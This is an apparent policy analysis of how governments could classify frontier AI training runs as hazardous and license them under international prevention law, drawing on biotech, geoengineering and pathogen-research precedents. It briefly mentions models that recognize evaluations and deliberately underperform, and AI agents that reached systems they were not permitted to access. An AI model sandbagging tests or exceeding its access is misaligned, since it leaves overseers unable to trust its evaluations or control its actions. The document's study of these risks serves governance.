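To judge whether a 100-million-dollar training run will work, a developer first trains a series of much smaller models, measures how well they predict text they have not seen, and extrapolates the results to the larger run. The usual measure is the pre-training loss, which is lower when prediction is better. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

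Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Loss also reflects improvements in method, which a count of operations does not capture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who considered loss a much better measure than compute alone for this reason.

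But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show whether a model has learned to design a virus or only improved its punctuation. It also does not include the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3, but Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the capability index, while o3 scored 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a regulator could not compare their figures unless they all used the same texts.

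Developers could also manipulate the perplexity figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some of the text. An auditor would notice such a crude trick, but Larsen et al. expect that subtler ones exist.

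The other way to forecast is to extend the trend from earlier models. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

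Because the curve is S-shaped, a dangerous skill can seem to appear suddenly. On a hacking test with an α of 4, a model one unit below the test's difficulty scores about 2 percent. If capability rises at the usual 0.55 units a year, next year's model scores about 14 percent and the following year's about 60 percent. Capability rose steadily, but an official who looked only at the first score might have thought the danger remote. A score near zero also gives little information about how far away the danger is, since a model three units below the difficulty would score close to zero too.

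Trends can also change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected only about a seventh of the recent improvement. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much, so the models were not necessarily seven times more dangerous than expected.

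Breaks can also come at different times for different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of posts begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 with its first reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If so, a regulator should base its forecasts on each developer's own models and smaller runs, because an industry average could easily miss one company's jump. Smaller runs help because the developer can use the same new methods in them as in the large run, but forecasts based on them are still likely to underestimate any method that works well only at full scale.

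### Evaluations during training

Developers save copies of an unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can run capability evaluations on each one. These evaluations measure a dangerous skill directly, unlike compute or a forecast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The developer asks novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compares how many in each group succeed. Some companies link the results to decisions about further development.

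Such tests take time and people, and small ones are unreliable. If 2 of 20 novices succeeded without the model and 6 of 20 with it, the difference could easily be luck, even though the success rate tripled. Automated tests are much faster, so a developer can run them at every checkpoint, but they are weaker evidence of what a real attacker could do in a laboratory.

A checkpoint can also look harmless because it is unfinished. After pre-training alone, a model may have learned a great deal about computer networks but respond poorly to instructions. Testers can address this by briefly training a copy to follow instructions, but that does not show what months of reinforcement learning will add. It also would not help much with models that recognize tests and score lower than they could.

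Access to evidence is another problem. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it examined how far AI had sped up the company's research. Even so, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But a government that has to justify its classification of a run could hardly rely on evidence that only the developer and a private evaluator had seen, so it would need a legal power to see that evidence.

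The first decision about whether a run is hazardous comes before there is a checkpoint to evaluate. The closest substitute is the developer's previous model. If that model came close to helping novices with pathogens, a larger successor trained with better methods should count as hazardous unless the developer can give a good reason to expect otherwise.

### Training data, purpose and the developer's record

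A company knows most of its training data before a run, and that data is the nearest equivalent to the listed substances that the Commission mentioned. A model trained largely on genetic sequences may be able to help design a virus with far less compute than a chatbot needs, which is why the 2023 American order applied a threshold of only 10²³ operations to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Considering the data can also avoid wrongly classifying a run as hazardous. For example, a very large model trained only on weather records would have no data from which to learn about hacking.

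It is harder to predict from the training data whether a general-purpose model will be hazardous. These models learn from much of the internet, and they can pick up dangerous skills from harmless material. For example, a model that writes good software also has much of the knowledge needed to attack it. That may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after Moonshot removed the cyberattack material.

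A developer's stated purpose is even weaker evidence, because the company can describe the model as an assistant. Stated purpose is most useful when it makes the danger plain. If a company says it is training an agent to find flaws in foreign software, the government needs little more information to decide whether the run is hazardous.

The developer's record is also available before training, at least for established companies, including the abilities of its earlier models, its past security failures, and the accuracy of its earlier forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and, if necessary, hold back their models. The Commission likewise views risk as mainly a matter of how people carry on an activity.

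A careful developer's runs can still fall within the Articles, just as a well-run reactor still needs a licence. A poor safety record is a good reason to look closely at a run that would otherwise seem harmless, while a good record should mostly affect the conditions of the permit. Regulators would have no record to assess for a new company, and they would also have to avoid punishing candour, since a company that reports every incident will appear to have a worse record than one that reports none.

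### A staged test

Since each sign is unreliable in a different way, a government could combine them in stages, using the signs that are easy to check to decide which runs to examine for those that take more work.

1. **First filter.** A developer registers any planned run above 10²⁵ operations, including later training. A developer whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount registers all its substantial runs, whatever their size. Runs on data about pathogens or similar dangers have a lower limit.
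2. **Forecast before training.** The developer predicts the model's dangerous abilities from smaller runs and its previous model, giving a range and allowing for later training and heavy use of compute at run time. If the top of the range reaches a level at which people abroad could suffer disastrous harm, the government classifies the run as hazardous and requires a permit before it starts.
3. **Evaluation during training.** The developer tests checkpoints at fixed points, including before and after reinforcement learning. If a result exceeds the forecast, the government classifies the run again.

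Developer size is one of the criteria because of Kaplan's figures. The Claude models that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations came from one of the richest AI companies, so a filter based on developer spending would have caught them all, however efficient they were. The disadvantage is that this filter would also catch a rich company's many harmless runs, so registration should require little more than a form and a few automated tests.

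The main weakness of the second stage is that the developer makes the forecast and has an interest in keeping it low. The government could ask for the results of the smaller runs and compare the developer's past forecasts with the actual results. A developer that had repeatedly forecast too low would have to use a wider range. The range also needs an upper limit, since someone could always imagine a sudden leap in ability. A new method or a recent break in the trend might give a properly informed observer good reason to expect one.

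### False alarms and misses

Suppose, for illustration, that developers start 1,000 sizeable runs in a year, of which 10 are hazardous. The first filter selects 100 runs, including 9 of the hazardous ones. The forecasts then clear 70 of the 91 harmless runs, but also wrongly clear one hazardous run. The government treats the remaining 29 runs as hazardous, although only 8 are. This is far less work than examining all 1,000 runs, but each stage misses one hazardous run.

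Evaluations can catch one of the two hazardous runs that were missed, provided that developers also test the runs their forecasts cleared. If they test only the 29 runs the forecasts flagged, the staged approach is more likely to miss a hazardous run than the first filter alone. The government would need other ways to find the hazardous run that the filter never selected, such as checking a random sample of smaller runs or listening to employees who report concerns.

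Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. If examining a run costs a million dollars and a disaster would cost a trillion, the examination is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in a million. A company with ten employees might reasonably object, as Sacks does, that the million dollars comes from its own budget. This is a good argument for a cheap first stage, or for having the government pay for small developers' tests, but a weaker one for a high threshold, because missing a dangerous run could cost so much more than the examination.

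Misses also happen in practice. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's law did not apply to OpenAI's hacking incident, after the governor had vetoed a broader bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the general difficulty as an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. A staged test reduces this problem because the early stages produce the evidence a government needs to adjust the later ones.

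But developers will adapt to any test. Lorica notes that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pre-trained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. A regulator therefore needs to update the thresholds at least once a year while efficiency improves at close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

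The hazardous run most likely to be missed is one in which a small developer trains published weights a little further. Such a run might use less than a thousandth of the original run's compute, and the authorities may not know about the developer. A government could require anyone who modifies a model above a certain level of ability to register, but it would have trouble finding those who ignored the rule. The original run is easier to find, so if its developer intends to publish the weights, the forecast for that run should cover what others could turn the model into with modest further training.

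## How biotechnology, geoengineering and pathogen research were classed as hazardous

Governments faced a similar problem with genetic engineering, proposals to cool the planet, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In each field, they had to decide whether the work was hazardous while the evidence was thin and the possible benefits were large. The resulting rules differ greatly in what triggers them and in whether they require a permit.

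### Barboza's list of dangerous things

Scientists working on genetic engineering were the first to treat it as hazardous. In the early 1970s, the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other researchers asked laboratories to suspend certain kinds of work, although nobody had been hurt. Participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, issued guidelines based on this principle in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

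By 1990, companies were testing modified organisms outdoors, and the International Law Commission considered naming such organisms in its articles. Some members and governments wanted a list so that states would know what they were agreeing to. Barboza (1990), in *Sixth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences*, proposed listing dangerous things rather than dangerous activities. An activity would involve risk if it meant handling dangerous substances, using technologies that produce hazardous radiation, or introducing dangerous genetically altered organisms or dangerous micro-organisms into the environment. Genetically altered organisms were those whose genetic material had changed in a way that does not occur naturally, and they were dangerous if they created a risk to people, property or the environment. Barboza took most of this from the Council of Europe's draft rules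 on compensation.

Barboza thought that handling something on the list would itself alert the operator and the host state that they might have duties. It would not prove that the activity was covered, since an explosives factory far from any border endangers only people nearby. An annex could also list a substance only in certain quantities or concentrations. A compute threshold similarly sets an amount that prompts a closer look.

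The International Law Commission (1990) recorded three views of the proposal. Some members welcomed a list of examples. Others would accept only a complete list, because examples would leave states unsure of their duties. A third group opposed any list because it would shift the topic from compensating victims to controlling risky activities. Some members also noted that the definition omitted dams, which can do serious harm across a border without involving a dangerous substance, radiation or an organism. Barboza replied that the list was only meant to make the idea of significant risk more precise, and that somebody would always have to assess the actual risk.

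In 1995 a working group of the International Law Commission said it was too early to list the activities the articles would cover. How precisely the articles had to define their scope depended on what states might have to pay for, and the Commission had not yet settled the rules on liability. Until it did, the group said, the Commission could assume that the articles covered the types of activity listed in three European conventions. In 1997 the Commission postponed its work on liability, so it never reached the stage at which it had planned to reconsider a list, and the final Articles do not include one.

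If the Commission had adopted Barboza's definition, the Prevention Articles would almost certainly not cover AI. A model is not a substance, radiation or an organism, so the definition would have excluded it, as it did dams. The general test in Article 1 leaves the question open. But Barboza's proposal also supports the argument that AI falls outside the Articles, because everything he listed acts physically on bodies or the environment. His list included genetic engineering because of the organisms it produced, but did not include the knowledge of how to make them.

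Three conventions treat genetically modified organisms differently. The Council of Europe's 1993 *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage*, usually called the Lugano Convention, covers almost any professional work with them, from culturing to disposal, if the organism poses a significant risk given its properties, the modification and the conditions of the work. Explosive and toxic substances count as dangerous automatically. The 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents expressly excludes the accidental release of modified organisms, and the 1991 Espoo Convention, on environmental impact assessment across borders, does not list work with them.

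The Lugano Convention makes whoever controls a dangerous activity pay for the damage it causes, whether or not they were at fault. It does not require a permit. An operator can escape liability by proving that somebody else caused the damage on purpose, despite safety measures suited to the danger. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer from liability for a terrorist's misuse of its model only if the developer had good safeguards. Nine states signed the convention, none ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

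### Permits for modified organisms

In 1990, what is now the EU introduced permits for some genetic modification work through two directives, both of which it has since replaced. The directive on contained use applies to modified micro-organisms in laboratories and factories. The user assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes, from negligible to high risk. The user must also notify the authorities before a building is first used for such work. After that, work in the lowest class can proceed without further notice, but moderate- or high-risk work needs the authority's written consent before it starts.

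The directive on deliberate release requires written consent before anyone releases a genetically modified organism outdoors, even for a small trial, and separate consent before anyone sells it. Each decision depends on an assessment of that particular organism. The preamble sets out a step-by-step approach, in which a developer reduces containment and increases scale only if earlier steps suggest this is safe. This is an attractive model for AI, and internal testing followed by hosted access would fit it fairly well. Publishing the weights would not, because it has no limited first stage comparable to a one-hectare field trial.

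Both directives apply based on how an organism was modified, without requiring prior proof that it is harmful. They therefore cover dangerous organisms early, but also many harmless ones. Critics have long complained that older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation, are exempt from most of the rules. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants like conventionally bred ones. A government that began with a broad rule for AI training could narrow it in the same way, though the EU took 35 years to reach that agreement on plants.

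The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living modified organisms that cross borders. Before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing state. That state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, on the basis of a risk assessment. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and its silence does not count as consent. Organisms intended for contained use are exempt from this procedure, and grain for food or animal feed has a simpler one.

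Other provisions of the Cartagena Protocol are closer to the Prevention Articles. Parties must take measures to prevent modified organisms from crossing borders unintentionally, such as requiring a risk assessment before the first release. If a party learns of a release that may spread to another state and do significant harm there, it must notify that state.

The Cartagena Protocol covers only living modified organisms. If a company emails the genetic sequence of a modified microbe to a laboratory abroad, the Protocol does not require the importing state's consent, even though the laboratory could use the sequence to make the organism. Model weights are more like the sequence than the organism, so extending the Protocol's approach to AI would leave out the weights that developers export. The United States, which grows more modified crops than any other country, has never joined the Protocol.

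### Rules for geoengineering at sea

Geoengineering means large-scale intervention in the climate. One method is to spread iron in the ocean so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Another, solar radiation modification, would reflect some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere from aircraft.

Treaty bodies classed ocean fertilization as potentially harmful before anybody had tried it on a large scale. They had evidence from small trials and models that it could disrupt marine food chains and use up oxygen in deeper water. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron in the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. The following year, the parties to the London Convention and the London Protocol, two treaties on dumping at sea, agreed that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead.

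In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have properly considered the risks. The parties made an exception for small studies in a controlled setting, provided these are thoroughly assessed first. The decision is not binding, because it only invites governments to act, though it is often described as a moratorium.

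The research exception depends on an experiment being much smaller than full deployment. Scientists can learn about the stratosphere by releasing a few kilograms of particles, which is too little to cool the Earth. AI research can also begin with small models, but a full-size training run produces the same dangerous weights whether the developer calls it research or a product. An exception for AI research would therefore have to limit the size of the run or what developers may do with the weights.

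In 2012 a project off the west coast of Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea, partly to try to revive salmon stocks. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make their earlier position binding law. It would forbid parties to allow listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless the list provides for a permit. Ocean fertilization is the only kind listed so far, and only legitimate research could get a permit for it. The parties could add other techniques, and in 2023 they named four they were considering, including brightening clouds over the sea, and urged that any activity beyond legitimate research be deferred.

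The amendment is not in force because it needs acceptance by two thirds of the Protocol's more than 50 parties, and only a handful have accepted it. States agreed fairly quickly that ocean fertilization was hazardous and needed a permit, but over a decade later most had still not accepted a duty to require one.

### When the duty of prevention begins for solar geoengineering

No treaty deals specifically with solar radiation modification. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the customary duty to prevent harm across borders applies to it anyway. The feared effects include changes in rainfall, disruption of the monsoon and damage to the ozone layer. Stopping suddenly after long use would also be dangerous, because the suppressed warming would return quickly. The evidence for these risks comes from models, since nobody has deployed the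 technology.

Sulyok sets out three ways to read the duty, which differ in when it begins and what it requires:

- **A ban in advance.** States may not allow the technology as long as they cannot rule out significant harm abroad. The duty applies before anyone deploys it, and perhaps before anyone develops it.
- **Permission with safeguards.** States may allow a project if it meets legal conditions set beforehand, such as an environmental assessment and full disclosure.
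- **Control of side effects.** States may go ahead and must take reasonable steps to limit the damage. They would still have to assess the impact first, but the duty would mostly concern harm that had already begun.

Sulyok rejects the idea that the duty to prevent harm only controls side effects, because the duty would then prevent very little. That seems right. The argument that the duty requires a ban goes further. Sulyok notes that the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering in December 2024, and compares a ban with the EU's AI Act, which forbids certain uses of AI because their risks are unacceptable. But lawmakers can forbid an activity even when no international duty requires it, so these examples show only that a ban is possible.

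A ban also fits badly with the Prevention Articles, which apply to lawful activities and require the State of origin to reduce risks it cannot eliminate. If every activity were unlawful whenever a state could not rule out disaster, nuclear power would be unlawful too, and the Articles would apply to almost nothing. Sulyok's argument is stronger for solar geoengineering, because spraying enough to cool the planet would certainly change conditions in other countries, whereas most AI training runs will probably harm nobody abroad.

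The International Law Commission's guidelines on protecting the atmosphere, finished in 2021, come closest to permitting an activity with safeguards. According to Sulyok, they call for prudence and caution, openness, and environmental impact assessment in any large-scale modification of the atmosphere. The guidelines are not binding, and Sulyok complains that words like "prudence" are hard to apply to a particular project. A licence for AI training would be just as hard to apply if it only told developers to be careful.

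Sulyok says that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where no material harm had occurred. That may be too pessimistic, because Costa Rica lost the case about its road without proof of significant harm. If the same reasoning applies to new technologies, a state could breach its duty by approving a project without an assessment, even if the project caused no harm.

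The International Law Commission's 1996 draft also required states to ensure that preventive measures did not simply move a risk elsewhere or turn it into a different kind of risk, but the 2001 Articles have no such provision. The rule would have been relevant to solar geoengineering, which could do both by reducing heatwaves in one region while causing droughts in another.

Governments have meanwhile taken different approaches to geoengineering. In 2025, Florida made it a crime to release substances into the atmosphere to change the weather or the climate, after a debate influenced by the false theory that aircraft trails are secret chemical sprays. The same year, a British government research agency announced about 57 million pounds for research on cooling the climate. It planned to allow a few small outdoor experiments, provided the researchers published an environmental assessment and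 consulted local people. A ban is therefore not always good evidence that a properly informed observer would consider the technology hazardous.

### Laboratory licences and gain-of-function research

Pathogen research was the only one of these fields in which governments could cite deaths from accidents. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox, and investigators traced the virus to a laboratory in the building where she worked. Licensing did not prevent a leak in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed research site at Pirbright and infected British cattle.

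The United States regulates possession of the most dangerous pathogens through a list. The list began after a man ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, and the rules became much stricter after the anthrax letters of 2001. A laboratory that wants to keep or use a listed agent must register with the government, accept inspections and have its staff vetted. Officials review the list at least every two years. Lists can work when specialists revise them this often, but neither Barboza nor his critics could promise such frequent revision for a global treaty.

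A list of pathogens does not distinguish between routine tests on a virus and experiments that make it more dangerous. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin showed how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between humans. The work might help public health officials recognize dangerous mutations in viruses carried by wild birds. It was also hazardous because the modified virus could escape and the published method could help someone recreate it.

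An American advisory board at first asked both teams to leave details out of their papers, but later agreed to the publication of revised versions. The Dutch government required the Rotterdam team to get an export licence before sending its manuscript to a journal abroad, under rules on goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The team got the licence but challenged the requirement in court. It lost in 2013, and an appeal court later annulled that judgment without deciding whether the requirement was lawful. This is perhaps the closest precedent for controlling model weights, because the government required permission to send information rather than a pathogen.

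Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017. In 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to dangerous experiments and asked for a stricter policy, which the White House published in July 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes the policy.

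The new policy seems to apply to all pathogens, while earlier rules focused on those that might cause a pandemic. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, including experiments that help pathogens spread or evade the immune system, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Before applying for funding, scientists must identify other work that might create a seriously harmful agent and assess its risks and benefits. An independent board will then review the work, which the funding agencies used to do themselves. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding and be barred from new life science grants for up to five years.

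SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will complicate matters. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

 

The government suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and those projects remain suspended. A regulator that asks whether an AI model "could be dangerous", without saying how dangerous and to whom, would probably make similar mistakes.

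The policy is also a condition of government funding rather than a licence, so a company that uses its own money can still do the banned experiments unless another law stops it. The government would need Congress to extend the ban to privately funded work. A similar funding condition would cover little frontier AI training, because private companies pay for most of it.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making such cells, warned in the journal *Science* against creating them. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror version. The viruses and microbes that normally keep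 bacteria in check might miss it too. A mirror bacterium could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists who classed it as hazardous thought it was at least a decade away. Their reasons were entirely theoretical but rested on well-understood biology. They considered the objection that a mirror bacterium would starve because it could not digest ordinary food, and replied that it could live on some nutrients that have no mirror forms.

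The 2026 American policy bans federal funding for mirror life, but 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet passed a law against it and that scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage. They disagree partly about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, and a single molecule cannot reproduce. But each advance in making larger mirror molecules makes it easier to build a whole mirror cell. If governments forbid only that final step, it may be easy by the time anyone wants to take it. A government that regulated only the release of AI models would face a similar problem, since the capability would already exist before release.

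### How far the comparison with AI holds

Modified organisms and aerosols clearly meet the Articles' requirement of physical consequences, but model weights do nothing until someone runs them. The table compares several things a person might release, including information about a virus.

| What is released | How it could cause harm | Whether anyone can undo the release |
|---|---|---|
| A modified or enhanced organism | It infects, competes or interbreeds without further human help | Rarely, once it has spread |
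| Particles in the stratosphere | They change temperature and rainfall | They fall out within a year or two, but stopping after long use causes rapid warming |
| The genetic sequence of a virus | Someone has to make the virus | No |
| Access to a model on a company's servers | Users misuse it, or it sends harmful commands to other machines | The company can switch it off |
| Published model weights | Someone has to run the model | No |

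Published weights are most like a genetic sequence, but they are easier to use. Making a virus from its sequence takes a laboratory and considerable skill, whereas running a model takes only suitable computers. A model running as an agent can also carry out long tasks without further instructions, and in that respect it is more like the organism than the sequence.

The treaties on biotechnology and geoengineering regulate physical things but not information. Only pathogen research offers precedents for restricting information, and these are weak because the American board's advice about the bird flu papers was not binding and the Dutch licence concerned a single team. A state could cite these precedents to show that governments sometimes treat information as hazardous, but the precedents do not show that information meets the test in Article 1.

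The comparison with AI is stronger on uncertainty. Governments and treaty bodies restricted field trials of modified crops and ocean fertilization before either had caused a disaster, so the absence of an AI disaster is no reason to leave AI unregulated. The quality of the evidence still matters. The warning about mirror bacteria followed from known facts about immune systems, and the biological misuse of AI has a similarly clear path to harm. The theory behind loss of control is less settled, but there have been real incidents in which AI agents got into systems they were not supposed to reach, while there have been none involving mirror bacteria.

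All these technologies also have good uses, but giving up AI would be a far greater sacrifice. Few laboratories were trying to make mirror bacteria and nobody was selling them, so researchers could renounce them without losing much. Frontier AI developers have billions of dollars in revenue and competitors close behind. The voluntary restraint of Berg and his colleagues is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies will do without a legal requirement.

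Concerns about AI and pathogens have also begun to overlap. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the American government is reviving biosecurity programmes it had cut, amid fears that AI could enable biological attacks. Laboratory licences and checks on synthetic DNA orders would make such attacks harder whichever AI model the attacker used. These measures would reduce the risk from AI training, but they would not settle whether the training itself needs a permit.

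### Whether the Prevention Articles led to any of these rules

There is no sign that states adopted any of these regimes because they thought the Prevention Articles required it. Several date from before the Commission finished the Articles in 2001, including the EU's first directives (1990), the Lugano Convention (1993) and the Cartagena Protocol (2000). Mostly, the regimes influenced the Articles, since Barboza borrowed from the Council of Europe's draft and the 1995 working group relied on existing conventions.

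The Articles appear in one later negotiation, in which the parties to the Cartagena Protocol discussed liability for damage from modified organisms. The secretariat circulated the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), which included the Articles. The cover note says only that this was for participants' information. The preamble to the parties' 2010 agreement refers to the Rio Declaration and the Cartagena Protocol, but not to the Articles.

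The American policy on pathogens mainly aims to protect Americans, and it extends to laboratories abroad (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). A state applying the Prevention Articles would instead be concerned with an American laboratory that endangers people in other countries.

States may still have acted partly because they felt a duty to their neighbours that predates the Articles. The Convention on Biological Diversity repeats the principle that a state must not let activities under its control damage the environment of other states, and the 2010 decision on geoengineering cites that provision when it allows small experiments. But the decision only invites governments to act, so it is only weak evidence that they believed the law already required them to.

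## What prior authorization of a training run would require

If a government finds that a planned training run meets all four criteria in Article 1, then under Articles 5, 6 and 7 it needs laws that give it control over the run, an assessment of the harm the run could do abroad, and a decision on whether to allow it, all before the developer starts. The Commission left most of the details to each state, but most of the American bills of 2025 and 2026 would still not meet these requirements, usually because they leave the decision to the company or postpone it until the model exists.

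### Laws and inspections

Article 5 requires monitoring, by which the International Law Commission meant the inspections that states generally make of hazardous activities. The Commission noted that a state can arrange these inspections before it approves anything, and suggested giving the people concerned a chance to make their case. An AI law that met Article 5 would have to let officials demand test results, enter data centres and stop a run.

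A company could avoid authorization by training a model without telling anyone. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest data centres give auditors anonymized reports on how they use their chips. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor would not learn what it is computing.

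Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a US federal agency could not introduce permits for AI without new legislation from Congress. They expect such permits to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which they think probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If the Articles bound the United States, the lack of a statute would not excuse a failure to require authorization, because Article 5 calls for legislation where a State needs it.

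A government would also need permission for its own training runs. Article 6 covers any hazardous activity, and the Commission's remarks on notification expressly include projects that the State itself plans. If a defence ministry wanted to train a frontier model, a separate authority should probably decide whether to authorize it.

### What counts as permission

The Commission defined authorization as permission from governmental authorities and let States choose its form. Either a licence or a minister's signed order would qualify.

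Only government approval before a training run would satisfy Article 6, since a company that has merely given notice may start the run even if the government objects. Registration is insufficient for the same reason, unless the authority can refuse to register a run, in which case registration works as a licence. Belfield proposes that companies start by telling the government about planned frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, similarly distinguishes a treaty that makes states notify each other before training from one that makes them get approval.

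Some permit systems treat a regulator's silence as consent once a deadline has passed. Article 6 does not expressly rule this out. Officials who read an assessment, find it adequate and let the deadline pass have arguably made a decision. But Article 7 requires the permission to be based on an assessment, which it is not if nobody had time to read it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of European environmental rules in 2001, holding that Belgium could not grant permits by silence because its authorities had to examine every application.

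A shortage of staff could easily produce this result with AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation was late. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

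A company's own safety policy, however strict, cannot count as authorization, because a government has to give the permission. States have been held accountable before for leaving too much to industry. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately. A government can still write a good company policy's commitments into the permit, so that the company can't relax them on its own.

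Private auditors are more acceptable, because the Commission let a State choose a non-governmental body to evaluate the risk assessment, provided the government accepts responsibility for that body's conclusions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan in July 2026, would license independent organizations to verify what developers do. Using such organizations is compatible with Article 7, but the timing of their audits is not. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, which discusses a draft from the previous month, the audits come after training and no federal agency gets a veto.

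Informal pressure is another possibility. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6, then gave the company "the green light" for a broad launch, according to a report cited by the Center for American Progress. The think tank regards this as government approval in practice. But Article 6 obliges a State to *require* permission, and a request that a company may lawfully refuse is not a requirement. The request also came after the model had been trained.

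A government could perhaps issue one permit for a whole class of runs, as regulators often do for minor discharges into rivers. A class permit seems acceptable for repeated small updates to a model the authority has already examined. It would make little sense for a run meant to produce a model more capable than any earlier one, because the authority would have nothing similar to assess.

The closest American proposal to Article 6 is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as a permit system in which the agency would have access to developers' data centres and could adjust the definition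 of "advanced" AI. The bill goes well beyond the Articles by banning superintelligence outright. The pause departs less from them, because if Article 6 applied in a country that had no authority able to grant permits, new hazardous runs there would also have to wait until it created one.

### Larger runs, new training and new tools

Article 6 requires permission for a new hazardous activity and for a major change to an existing one. A company would need permission for a run ten times larger than its last whether the government defines the activity as a single run or as the company's whole development programme at a data centre. Under the first definition, the larger run is a new activity. Under the second, it is a major change, much like the additional production capacity that the Commission gives as an example.

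The definition matters more for small increases. If a run's permit sets a maximum number of operations somewhat above the planned number, the company can train a few days longer without applying again.

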